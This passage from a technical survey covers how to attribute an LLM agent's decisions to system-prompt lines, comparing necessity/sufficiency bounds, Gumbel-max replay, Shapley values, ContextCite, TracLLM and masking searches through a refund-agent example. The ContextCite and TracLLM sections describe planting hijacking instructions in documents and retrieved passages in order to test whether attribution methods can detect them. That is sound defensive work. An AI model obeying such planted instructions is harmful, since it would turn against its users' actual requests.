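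Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. The bounds already assume exogeneity, which means that whether the lines are present is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. An investigator who changes only the prompt meets this condition, but one who compares old logs may not. For example, if the shop used line A only in its chat for premium members, those customers may have received more refunds for other reasons. The rates must also come from the request in question, not from an average over all customers, and there must be enough reruns to estimate them accurately.

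A second assumption, monotonicity, narrows the range to a single number. Under this assumption, adding the lines never turns an approval into a refusal, so PN equals its lower bound, which is 0.78 for the pair and 0.02 for line A. The assumption seems reasonable for instructions that only encourage generosity, but nobody can check it directly because each run uses only one prompt. It could fail if "never lose a customer" sometimes led the agent to consider fraud and refuse a request it would otherwise have approved.

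According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. The lower bound explains this rule, because if p is more than twice q, PN must be above one half, which meets the standard of "more probable than not". Together, the two lines raise the approval rate by a factor of 4.5, so they would easily pass this test. Line A raises it by a factor of 1.02, and a court that considered the lines separately would hold neither responsible.

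The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding a cause would have produced the outcome in a case where the cause and the outcome were both absent. For a run that had neither line and ended in refusal, the probability that adding line A would have changed the decision to approval is between 0.84 and 1, by Tian and Pearl's bounds. Line A is almost never necessary but nearly always sufficient, as expected under overdetermination.

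*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) estimates simpler versions of both quantities by rerunning eight commercial models. For necessity, the researchers change one factor in the input and count how often the decision changes. For sufficiency, they keep that factor, remove the other changeable information and count how often the decision stays the same. By these measures, line A would score 0.12 on necessity and 0.87 on sufficiency. In their tests, models matched clients with financial advisors or rated prompts for risk, and named the three factors that had influenced them most. The researchers then ranked these factors by each score. Across models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for advisor matching and from 0.38 to 0.87 for risk ratings. A claim that a factor "mattered" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the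 factor was necessary or sufficient.

### Replaying the same random draws

Instead of settling for a range, one could try to rerun the logged decision itself, with the same randomness and a different prompt. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, developed ways to do this at about the same time. Both use the Gumbel-max trick, which separates a model's probabilities from the luck of the draw. For every token t that could come next, the software draws a random number uₜ from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability pₜ and picks the token with the highest total:

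next token = the t with the largest log pₜ + uₜ

Over many draws, each token comes up in proportion to its probability. To find out what would have happened with another prompt, we keep the numbers uₜ fixed and let only the probabilities change.

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token so they can recreate the numbers later. Reusing the original seed isn't enough when restarting partway through a reply, because the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. For text whose random numbers nobody saved, Ravfogel and colleagues sample numbers that could have produced it, which gives a range of possible alternatives. In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), educational software changes the target score in a prompt and replays the saved numbers to get a version of a student's writing that deserves a different score but stays close to the original.

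The method has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the software drew the more likely one. If a new prompt raises that token's probability to 0.7, the replay must pick it again, whereas a fresh draw would pick the other token 30% of the time. Oberst and Sontag introduced this approach for medical decisions in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), where they prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes.

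If the refund decision is a single draw between two tokens, the method amounts to drawing one number between 0 and 1 and approving if it is below the approval rate. The same number then determines the decision under all four prompts. The 90 approvals in 100 runs fall into four groups:

| Number drawn | Approvals | What the approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.20 | 20 | neither line |
| 0.20 to 0.87 | 67 | either line |
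| 0.87 to 0.88 | 1 | line B |
| 0.88 to 0.90 | 2 | both lines |

On this account, about three quarters of the approvals are overdetermined. Line A was necessary in two of the 90, which gives the PN of 0.02 reported earlier.

The table partly reflects the choice of sampling method, not just the agent. Software that draws a number u and uses u when the lines are present, but 1 − u when they are absent, would produce the same rates of 90% and 20%. But a run would then end in approval under both prompts only if u were between 0.80 and 0.90, so 80 of the 90 approvals would depend on the lines and PN would be 0.89. The two programs can't be distinguished by rerunning them, however many times, because each rerun shows the decision under only one prompt.

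This second program is contrived, but ordinary ones can have the same problem. A common way to sample is to lay the options end to end between 0 and 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number lands. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four options in which swapping the last two changes the counterfactual outcome without changing any probability. With a language model, the counterfactual outcome could depend on the order of tokens in its vocabulary. Gumbel-max avoids this, but it isn't the only method with counterfactual stability, and Ravfogel and colleagues defend it partly because it is simple and has been used before.

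Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the whole approach as a general account of counterfactuals. He argues that the sampling step is meant to be truly random, so there is no hidden number to hold fixed. To learn what the model would have done with another prompt, one simply runs it on that prompt. He adds that stability biases the answer towards the original output, which makes it harder to find the changes that would have altered it. The three approaches compare as follows:

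| | PN of both lines | PN of line A, with B kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and Pearl's bounds | 0.78 to 0.89 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Same random draws (Gumbel-max) | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Fresh run (Beckers) | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Beckers's proposal is easy to carry out and needs no access to the sampler. But it can give a line that doesn't change the approval rate almost the same PN as line A, which is odd if PN is used to assign blame. Suppose the prompt also contains a line about the shop's opening hours, and removing it leaves the approval rate at 90%. A fresh run without the line would still end in refusal 10% of the time, so the line's PN would be 0.10. One therefore has to compare the result with fresh runs of the unedited prompt. Beckers also gives an example in which PN could be anything from 0 to 1 if one assumes hidden numbers. That example requires the outcome to be at least as likely without the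 cause as with it, so it doesn't undermine the bounds for the refund.

All three approaches support the same conclusion in the refund case, but they can disagree. If a line raised the approval rate from 40% to 50%, the probability that it caused a given approval would be between 0.20 and 1 using the bounds, 0.20 using replayed draws, and 0.60 using a fresh run. Whether the line "probably" caused the approval would then depend on which approach we chose, and since no data can settle that choice, the best answer is the full range from 0.20 to 1.

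Replaying the draws also works less well when the agent writes out its reasoning first. Stability applies to each token, but once one token differs, every later token is drawn after different text. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this when they edited the small model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and replayed sentences about visiting the museum. The city often changed, as intended, but so did unrelated details of the visit. A refund decision at the end of a long trace could therefore change in either direction, and PN could be anywhere within the bounds.

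The same token can also mean different things in different prompts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In another scene, option 2 means facing a lion. Replaying the draws favours option 2 again, even though the cautious choice has become a reckless one. They propose classifying each action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and carrying that over instead of the token. This makes more sense for decisions such as approve or refuse, but the answer depends on the categories someone chooses.

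### Lines that interact or set a tone

Line A's influence is 2 points when line B is present and 67 points when line B is absent, so no single figure holds in every prompt. Shapley values, which average a line's influence over the orders in which the lines could be added, would split the combined effect of 70 points almost evenly between the two, but line A's share would not match its influence in either case.

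Lines can also depend on each other. Suppose another prompt contains the line "apply the loyalty policy" and a separate line defining that policy as a refund for anyone with five past orders. If the agent approves the refund 90% of the time with both lines and 20% of the time otherwise, removing either line lowers the approval rate by 70 percentage points. The separate effects add up to 140 points, twice the effect of removing both. The but-for test correctly counts each line as a cause, but giving each line its own share of the effect does not work.

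Persona text can affect a decision by changing how the agent applies another instruction. A line such as "you are relaxed and warm" doesn't mention refunds, but it may affect what the agent treats as a small sum and so change the effect of line B. Without line B, it might have no effect on refunds at all. The approval then depends on the persona and the rule in combination, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused it.

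It is also unclear what "without the line" means. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues this using the example of changing a patient's gender in a prompt. The edit is exact, but it also alters how the model interprets the surrounding text, so the measured effect comes from several changes at once. Similarly, deleting "be generous to loyal customers" removes both an instruction and a hint that this customer's loyalty is relevant. Replacing the line with "treat loyal customers like anyone else" keeps the hint but reverses the instruction. The two edits measure different effects and may give different rates.

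In Pawar and colleagues' test of risk ratings, the effect of replacing the risk that a model had named first depended on the replacement. A contrasting risk changed the rating in 71% of trials on average, while another expression of the same kind of risk changed it in 31%. A claim that a line caused a decision therefore needs to specify what would have replaced the line.

### Effects that come back through the history

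Agents add one more difficulty, because their own earlier output becomes part of their input. Pona and colleagues describe the process with two equations:

actionₜ = f(stateₜ, noise)

stateₜ₊₁ = g(stateₜ, actionₜ, other noise)

The state includes the current prompt, so anything that changes an early action can affect later decisions, even if it doesn't affect them directly.

Suppose the refund agent opens the chat with "Don't worry, we look after our regulars", which it would not have written without lines A and B. Five messages later it approves the refund. If an investigator deletes both lines from the prompt for that last call but keeps the conversation as it was, the approval rate falls only from 90% to 85%. The drop is small because the agent's opening message, which is close to a promise, is still in the input. If the investigator reruns the whole conversation without the lines, the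 rate falls to 20%. The lines therefore account for 70 percentage points, of which 5 are a direct effect on the last call and 65 come through the conversation history.

The same split applies within one reply, since later tokens also depend on the reasoning trace. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) isolates the direct effect at each point by keeping the response fixed, running the model over it with the original and the edited prompt, and comparing the probabilities of the next token. Once a trace contains "this customer is loyal, so I should be generous", deleting line A may barely change the probability of approval. Line A may still have influenced the decision by leading the model to write that sentence.

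Measuring the total effect is harder, because the rest of the world would have responded differently too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) sets out a procedure for agents that control other systems:

1. Edit the original prompt.
2. Recover the randomness of the original run. The agent's own random numbers are known if its software recorded them, but those of the environment have to be inferred from what happened.
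3. Replay the agent's actions with the edited prompt and the same random numbers.
4. Simulate how the environment would have responded to the new actions.
5. Generate the agent's final report from the new actions and responses.

The refund agent's environment is a customer. Nobody knows how this customer would have replied to a cooler greeting, so the investigator has to invent the replies or have another model write them. The estimate of the total effect is then only as accurate as those simulated replies.

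A persona's effects can also outlast the conversation. If the agent saves a note such as "valued regular, be flexible" to its memory file, the persona may affect next month's decisions even after the owner has deleted the persona. It may also affect sub-agents that never receive the persona file, through the way the main agent words their tasks. A test that removes the persona only from the final call would miss these effects. An investigator therefore has to specify the point in the run from which the persona is removed, and the earlier that point is, the more of the run they have to reconstruct.

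## Editing the prompt and rerunning the model

The most direct way to test whether an instruction changed a decision is to remove the instruction and run the model again. This is easy with two lines, but a long system prompt may have a hundred, too many to test in every combination. Researchers have developed several procedures for choosing the edits and turning the results into scores. Most come from work on retrieved documents, which aims to find the passage that led to an answer, and few people have tried them on system prompt instructions.

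### One line at a time

Leave-one-out measures each line's influence as the drop in the probability of the decision when only that line is deleted. For a prompt with n lines, this takes n + 1 versions, the full prompt and one version without each line. In the refund example, the agent approves in 90% of runs with both lines, 88% with only line B, 87% with only line A and 20% with neither, so line A scores 0.02 and line B scores 0.03.

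Add-one-in instead adds a single line to a bare prompt that only states the task, and measures the rise. Here line A scores 0.67 and line B 0.68. The two tests are most useful together. A line that scores low on leave-one-out but high on add-one-in probably duplicates something else in the prompt. A line with the opposite pattern probably needs another line to work.

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, applied both tests to the kind of instructions that developers put in system prompts. They don't sample any replies. For each case they write one reply that complies with the policy and one that violates it, and compute a margin:

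M(x) = log p(compliant reply | x) − log p(violating reply | x)

Here x is the prompt, and each log-probability is an average per token. The procedure takes a prompt, the two replies and a list of possible additions, and returns an edited prompt:

1. Compute M for the full prompt and for the bare task.
2. Delete each line in turn and compute M again. If M rises by more than 0.2, mark the line for removal.
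3. Add each candidate line to the bare task. If M rises by more than 0.15, mark the line for insertion.
4. Make the marked edits and compute M once more. Keep the new prompt if M has risen by at least 0.1.

Each margin takes two passes through the model, one per reply, so a prompt with 20 lines and 5 candidate additions takes 56 passes.

Tang and colleagues tried this on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in five cases, including prompt injection and hazardous advice. In the privacy case, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. Leave-one-out identified a line expressing urgency as the biggest risk and a rule against disclosing personal data as the strongest protection. After the researchers deleted the urgency line, added a policy statement and reinforced the protective lines, the margin rose by 14.41. This is oddly large for a per-token average, since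 it would multiply the odds by about 1.8 million. The figure may instead be a sum over the whole reply.

The margin rose in all five cases, including on reworded versions of the user's request. But Tang and colleagues only hypothesise that a larger margin leads to safer replies, and they report margins, not how often the model's replies were safe. They also chose the lines by hand to be recognisably risky or protective, which makes them easier to tell apart than those in an ordinary prompt.

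A line that scores zero on leave-one-out may still affect the answer once another part of the prompt is removed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a puzzle about how long some workers need for a job, with an extra instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. The model answered 1 in all five runs with the extra instruction and in all five without it. When the researchers kept that instruction but removed a requirement to convert units, four runs gave 60 and one gave 30, apparently because the model followed the instruction to go lower in that run.

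### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Applied to a prompt, it is a line's average effect over all the orders in which one could add the lines. If v(S) is the approval rate with only the lines in set S, the value of line i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain line i. The refund prompt has only two orders. If line A comes first, it raises the approval rate from 20% to 87%, and if it comes after line B, from 88% to 90%. The average of 0.67 and 0.02 is 0.345. Line B gets the average of 0.68 and 0.03, which is 0.355.

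The two Shapley values add up to 0.70, the joint effect of both lines, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.05. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists three properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The values add up to the joint effect (called efficiency), lines that contribute equally get equal values, and a line that never changes anything gets zero.

The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit, and line A's value of 0.345 doesn't predict the result of any edit to the refund prompt. Deleting line A would leave the number of approvals almost unchanged, rather than reduce it by a third. The value also isn't the probability that line A caused a given approval. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, that probability is between 0.02 and 0.13.

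The Shapley split can also be nearly the same in opposite situations. Compare the refund prompt with the one that contains "apply the loyalty policy" and a separate line defining that policy, where the agent approves 90% of the time with both lines and 20% otherwise:

| | Lines A and B, each enough alone | Policy and definition, each useless alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
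| Add-one-in | 0.67 and 0.68 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley | 0.345 and 0.355 | 0.35 and 0.35 |

The two cases differ in their interaction term, v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither), which is −0.65 for lines A and B and +0.70 for the policy and its definition. Without interaction terms, a reader can't tell from Shapley values whether deleting one line would remove the whole effect or none of it. Shapley values do at least draw attention to both duplicate lines, whereas leave-one-out would lead an investigator to ignore them.

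Interactions of this kind also occur in practice. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for five instruction components of an agent by running all 32 combinations. It reports 183 violations of submodularity, the condition that adding a component helps less when more of the others are already present, and concludes that choosing components greedily, one at a time, is therefore unreliable. The pattern of interference between components also reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so a result about which instruction matters may not carry over to a larger model.

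The number of combinations doubles with each added line. Ten lines have 1,024 combinations and a hundred have about 10³⁰, so for long prompts researchers sample random orders and average over them.

Random sampling of the replies can also keep the Shapley values from adding up to the measured total. Naudot and colleagues point out that each intermediate combination appears in the sum of all the values with both a plus and a minus sign, and that these terms don't cancel if one measures the combination afresh each time. Suppose the approval rate with only line A comes out as 87% when one computes line A's value, and as 83% when one computes line B's. The two values then add up to 0.72 instead of 0.70. Naudot and colleagues therefore measure each combination once and reuse the result. The values then add up to the measured total, but an error in a stored measurement affects every value that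 uses it.

Two variants change the averaging. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses Banzhaf values to study how four prompt fields affect a model's numerical estimates. These values give every combination of the other parts equal weight. They equal Shapley values when there are two lines, but with more lines they may not add up to the total effect. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adapts Shapley values to mutually exclusive components. This would suit personas, since a prompt normally contains an instruction to be formal or one to be chatty, but not both.

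### Random deletions: ContextCite and TracLLM

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to score many pieces of text with few calls. Their method takes a context split into pieces, usually sentences, along with a question and the model's response, and gives each sentence a score:

1. Flip a coin for each sentence and delete the ones that come up tails.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would give the original response to what is left, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
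3. Repeat with new coin flips, at least 32 times in their experiments.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

A small number of model calls is enough to find the sentences that matter because most responses depend on only a few. In theory, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to identify the two important sentences out of 98.

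Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two datasets contained questions about documents, and the third contained news articles to summarise. They measured how much less likely the response became when they removed the highest-scoring sentences. With 32 deletions, ContextCite did at least as well as attention weights, gradients and text similarity. They also planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is their most relevant result for system prompts, but an instruction that hijacks an answer has a much larger effect than most lines in a system prompt.

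A linear model assumes that each line has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this to fail when several sources contain the same information. Fitting their kind of model to the four refund rates, without the LASSO penalty, shows how:

| Lines in the prompt | Actual approval rate | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 95% |
| B only | 88% | 77% |
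| A only | 87% | 76% |
| Neither | 20% | 35% |

The fit correctly shows that both lines matter, but it predicts an 18-point drop from deleting line A, when the actual drop is 2 points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few of the random deletions and comparing the fit's predictions with their actual results, which would reveal the problem here.

Two later papers report that deletion methods have trouble with documents that repeat information. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether deletion scores can reveal if a model took a claim from a retrieved passage or from memory. The measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, tried on one of them with 64 deletions per claim, scored 0.507. According to the paper, the model can get the same fact from another passage or from memory,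 so deleting any one source changes little. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) finds that ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 deletions.

It also describes a procedure that builds test sets by masking parts of a page and dropping ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions, the procedure kept 68% of those whose evidence appeared once but only 37% of those whose evidence was repeated. A test set built this way will therefore overstate how well deletion methods work on repetitive text, and system prompts are often repetitive.

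Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, developed a successor for very long contexts. It takes n texts, an output and a number K, and returns the K texts that contributed most:

1. Divide the texts into equal groups, until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single text, for example with Shapley values from randomly drawn orders.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and split each in half.
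4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining group is a single text.

For a prompt of 100 lines and K = 5, this takes about 50 calls per random order, compared with 100 for ordinary Shapley sampling. The saving grows with the length of the prompt, because the number of rounds increases only with the logarithm of n.

To find the texts responsible for an output more reliably, Wang and colleagues also average only the largest effects a text has across the random orders, for instance the top 20%, and take the highest score from several scoring methods. This helps to catch a text that matters only alongside certain other texts, but the scores no longer estimate influence or divide a total effect among the texts. Line A would score 0.67, its effect when it comes first.

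In their main tests, they planted malicious texts and counted how many of the texts each method named were planted ones. Some were instructions to give a wrong answer, which they inserted at five random places in documents of 10,000 words or more. Others were false passages that a search system retrieved, usually several for the same question. These are the results for one dataset of each kind, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

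| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Seconds | Planted passages: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out failed because removing one planted text left copies that could still produce the wrong answer. "Each text alone", a form of add-one-in, did nearly as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, because any one copy was enough to produce that answer. It would do badly if the answer required two texts together. Wang and colleagues give the example of inferring that Alice is taller than Charlie from one sentence comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie. These results suggest trying add-one-in first for a system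 prompt with many overlapping rules.

### Searching for a group of lines

One can look for a group of lines whose removal changes the output, instead of scoring each line separately. Chang, Cao and colleagues proposed such a search in *XPROMPT* (2024), published in 2025 as *JoPA*. They use the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". Deleting "doctor" changes little because "patient" suggests a doctor, and deleting "patient" changes little because "doctor" suggests a patient. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "his" as the most important word.

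JoPA takes a prompt, the model's reply and a number k, and returns a set of k tokens:

1. Compute how sensitive the reply's probability is to each token, using gradients, and mask the k most sensitive tokens.
2. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, with the gradients guiding the choice, and swap them.
3. Keep the swap if it makes the original reply less likely, and otherwise undo it.
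4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The search takes one gradient computation and roughly one further call per swap. Used on whole lines with k = 2, it could start by masking line A and the line about opening hours, which leaves approval at 88%. Masking line B instead of the opening-hours line would then lower approval to 20%. But if the prompt had a third line with the same effect, masking any two would change little, and someone would have to think of trying k = 3.

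Chang and colleagues tested the method on about 110 user prompts from each of three datasets, with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. When they masked the three tokens the method chose in each news prompt, LLaMA-2's original reply kept 60% of its probability on average, compared with 91% for tokens chosen by leave-one-out and 94% for tokens chosen at random. The gaps were smaller on the other two datasets and mostly smaller with Vicuna. The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the leave-one-out software took 20 to 30 minutes.

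Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for a minimal edit that changes the character of what the model writes, for example from toxic to harmless. Unlike the methods that score a fixed reply, theirs lets the model answer again after every edit. It takes a prompt, a classifier that judges the outputs, and a threshold:

1. Sample several outputs from the full prompt and score them with the classifier. Continue only if the combined score is above the threshold.
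2. Replace each element of the prompt in turn with underscores, sample again and record the score.
3. If masking a single element brings the score below the threshold, that element is an explanation.
4. Mask pairs of the remaining elements, then larger sets, and skip any set that contains an explanation already found.
5. Stop after a set number of explanations or when time runs out.

Suppose the refund agent's score is its approval rate and the threshold is 50%. Masking line A or line B alone leaves the rate far above the threshold, but masking both lowers it to 20%, so the explanation is the two lines together. This agrees with Halpern's modified definition of causation. The search takes 40 runs at ten samples per version.

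The experiments used LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, with ten samples per prompt version, or 100 in the toxicity experiments. When a news headline led a model to write a right-leaning article, masking one word in the headline was usually enough to change the article's leaning. Goethals and colleagues then found new headlines containing the words that appeared most often in OLMo's explanations. OLMo's articles for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines.

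Longer story prompts were edited in whole sentences and typically needed more than one edit. One prompt contained a satirical argument about dog ownership. One of its sentences called any infringement on dog ownership immoral, and another condemned coercion against a person's dog. Masking both sentences together lowered the negative sentiment score from 0.96 to 0 with LLaMA and from 0.99 to 0 with OLMo. No single sentence counted as an explanation for either model, which is consistent with overdetermination.

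Some of the explanations may be noise, particularly for rare behaviour. In one toxicity example, OLMo produced toxic text in 6 of 100 runs, and an edit counted as an explanation if it brought the count below 5. If the true rate is 6%, rerunning the unedited prompt would also give a count below 5 about 28% of the time. The five edits listed for this prompt brought the count to 0 or 1, so they are unlikely to all be due to chance. A borderline result would need a second set of runs.

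Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't explain a model's default behaviour. If a model leans to the right whatever the headline, no edit to the prompt will change that. They argue that finding no explanation is still informative, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model rather than the prompt. This is reasonable after a thorough search, but a search that runs out of time may have missed an explanation that involves four or five lines together.

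A shortcut described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) has a similar weakness. It computes how much the log-probability of the response drops when one deletes each segment:

sᵢ = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without segment i)

It then converts the positive drops into shares of their total and labels any segment with a below-average share as something the model mainly knew already. The drops for lines A and B would be 0.022 and 0.034, or shares of 40% and 60%. Line A would therefore count as model knowledge, even though adding it to the bare prompt raises approvals from 20% to 87%.

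### How many runs it takes

Any method that samples replies has to tell a real difference from luck. To distinguish two rates p and q with a conventional 5% significance test, and to succeed 80% of the time, the usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For 90% and 88%, this gives about 3,800 runs with line A and 3,800 without it. For 90% and 80%, it gives about 200 of each. For 90% and 20%, it gives 4 of each, which is too few for the approximation to be reliable, but ten of each are plenty. Showing that lines A and B matter together therefore takes far fewer runs than measuring what either does alone.

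Small samples are also weak evidence that a line in the prompt has no effect. In the puzzle with the instruction to report a smaller number, removing the instruction changed none of five answers, which is compatible with a true rate of change as high as 45%.

Testing many lines takes even more runs per line, because some lines will appear to matter by chance. If none of a hundred lines had any effect, a test at the 5% significance level would still flag about five. The simplest correction raises the number of runs needed to detect a two-percentage-point difference from 3,800 to about 9,100 per version, or over 900,000 for the whole prompt. An investigator would do better to delete whole blocks of related lines first, with ten or twenty runs for each block, and then split only the blocks whose removal makes a large difference.

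The next table gives the number of prompt versions each method needs for a 100-line prompt. Methods that score a fixed reply need one or two passes per version, while methods that sample replies need all the runs just described.

| Method | Versions for 100 lines | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and add-one-in (Tang and colleagues) | 101 each | system-prompt instructions |
| Exact Shapley values (*More Is Not Always Better*) | about 10³⁰ | five instruction components of an agent |
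| ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | 32 to 256 | articles and other documents |
| TracLLM (Wang and colleagues) | about 50 per random order, if K = 5 | long documents and retrieved passages |
| JoPA (Chang and colleagues) | one per swap, plus a gradient | user prompts |
| Prompt-counterfactual explanations (Goethals and colleagues) | 101, plus up to 4,950 pairs | headlines, sentence fragments and story prompts |

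Only the first two rows concern the kind of instructions a developer writes. Wang and colleagues leave the system prompt out of their analysis for simplicity. Good results on documents may not carry over to system prompts, because a sentence in a document often supplies one fact, while a line in a system prompt may apply to every decision and overlap with many other lines.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, worked out how far one can reduce the cost of leave-one-out. Their method estimates all n scores to within an error proportional to ε, and the number of calls grows as

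√(log(1/ε)) / ε

which doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in their setting. The result assumes that the model responds smoothly as one gradually turns down its attention to parts of the prompt, and in tests on Llama-3.2-1B they found behaviour consistent with this. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it helps most when one scores thousands of separate tokens. With only a hundred lines, deleting each one is already cheap. It also estimates the same quantity as ordinary leave-one-out, so duplicate lines would still get scores near zero.

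### Scoring a fixed reply or letting the model answer again

ContextCite, JoPA and the margin test all keep a reply fixed and compute how likely the model is to produce it under each prompt, which removes the randomness of sampling. If the decision is a single token, such as "approve", one pass gives its exact probability, so an investigator can detect a drop from 90% to 88% without thousands of runs. Tang and colleagues add that scoring replies this way can reveal a rare failure that would otherwise take many samples to find.

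But most replies are longer than one token, and their probability depends on the wording as well as the decision. Suppose the shop assistant Pip refuses a refund with "Oh no, I'd love to help, but I can't do it without the receipt!" Deleting the line that makes Pip cheerful would make this sentence much less likely, but Pip might refuse just as often in plainer words. Leave-one-out on the fixed reply would then give the persona a large score for a decision it didn't affect.

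Comparing a compliant and a violating reply reduces this problem, because a change of tone affects both replies if they share a style. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the replies they chose, and suggest averaging over several pairs. For models that don't reveal probabilities, Wang and colleagues measure how much the wording of a new output overlaps with that of the old one, which again mixes up the decision and its phrasing. Sampling new replies and sorting them into approvals and refusals avoids this, but requires many more runs.

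Fixing the reply also hides effects that pass through earlier text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If researchers score only the second sentence and keep the first in place, the document that gave the birth year appears not to matter, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence. Likewise, if a reasoning trace stays in place, the score measures only the instruction's direct effect on the final answer.

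### What else an edit changes

Deleting a line from a prompt also shortens the prompt, moves everything after it and can change what the neighbouring lines mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the change in meaning with "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Similarly, a shop's system prompt might contain the lines "Always answer in English", "Refuse refunds without a receipt" and "The only exception is faulty goods". Deleting the receipt rule would make faulty goods an exception to answering in English.

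Masking shows that something is missing, but the visible gap can itself affect the output. In experiments by Goethals and colleagues, OLMo wrote a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs for a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate. Replacing only the word "to" with underscores reduced this to 1 of 10. The samples are small, but such a drop is unlikely to be luck alone. Since "to" has no political content, the model may have been reacting to the broken sentence.

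Replacing a line with neutral text of the same length avoids leaving a gap and keeps the later lines in place. For example, "be generous to loyal customers" could become "our boots come in many colours". Truly neutral text is hard to find, since a remark about boots might make the agent focus more on selling. Using several replacements helps, because an effect that appears with all of them is unlikely to come from any one. A line's position can also matter. Tang and colleagues always add new lines in the same place, and leave other positions and orders for future work.

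In defence of these methods, small edits often do little harm. When Chang and colleagues masked three random tokens in prompts about mental health counselling, LLaMA-2's original reply kept 96% of its probability, though it kept only 84% when they did the same with a set of general instructions. An investigator can run the same kind of check on a system prompt by deleting lines that should be irrelevant, such as the opening hours. If deleting those lines moves the approval rate by 5 points, a 5-point change after deleting line A means little.

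Rewording is another useful check. Goethals and colleagues replaced the words that appeared most often in their explanations with synonyms, for example "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister". The share of right-leaning articles fell from 49.8% to 31.4%, although the headlines meant much the same. If rewording line A changed the approval rate as much as deleting it did, the effect would come from the particular words rather than the instruction they express.

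## Experiments that remove or change the persona

A persona's traits tend to overlap, so deleting one line at a time works badly. Several research teams have therefore removed or swapped whole personas. Some saw large changes in behaviour and others saw none, but these results conflict less than they seem to.

### Story characters with and without their personas

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a persona changes an individual decision. It used 40 stories, half English short stories and half Chinese scripts for short dramas. An extraction model cut each story off a little past the middle and wrote a persona for every main character, with traits, manner of speaking, relationships, secrets and goals. Six models from different companies then played the characters in all 40 stories from that point on, with no plot to follow. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the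 240 replays and listed 3,846 decision points, where a character made a choice with consequences.

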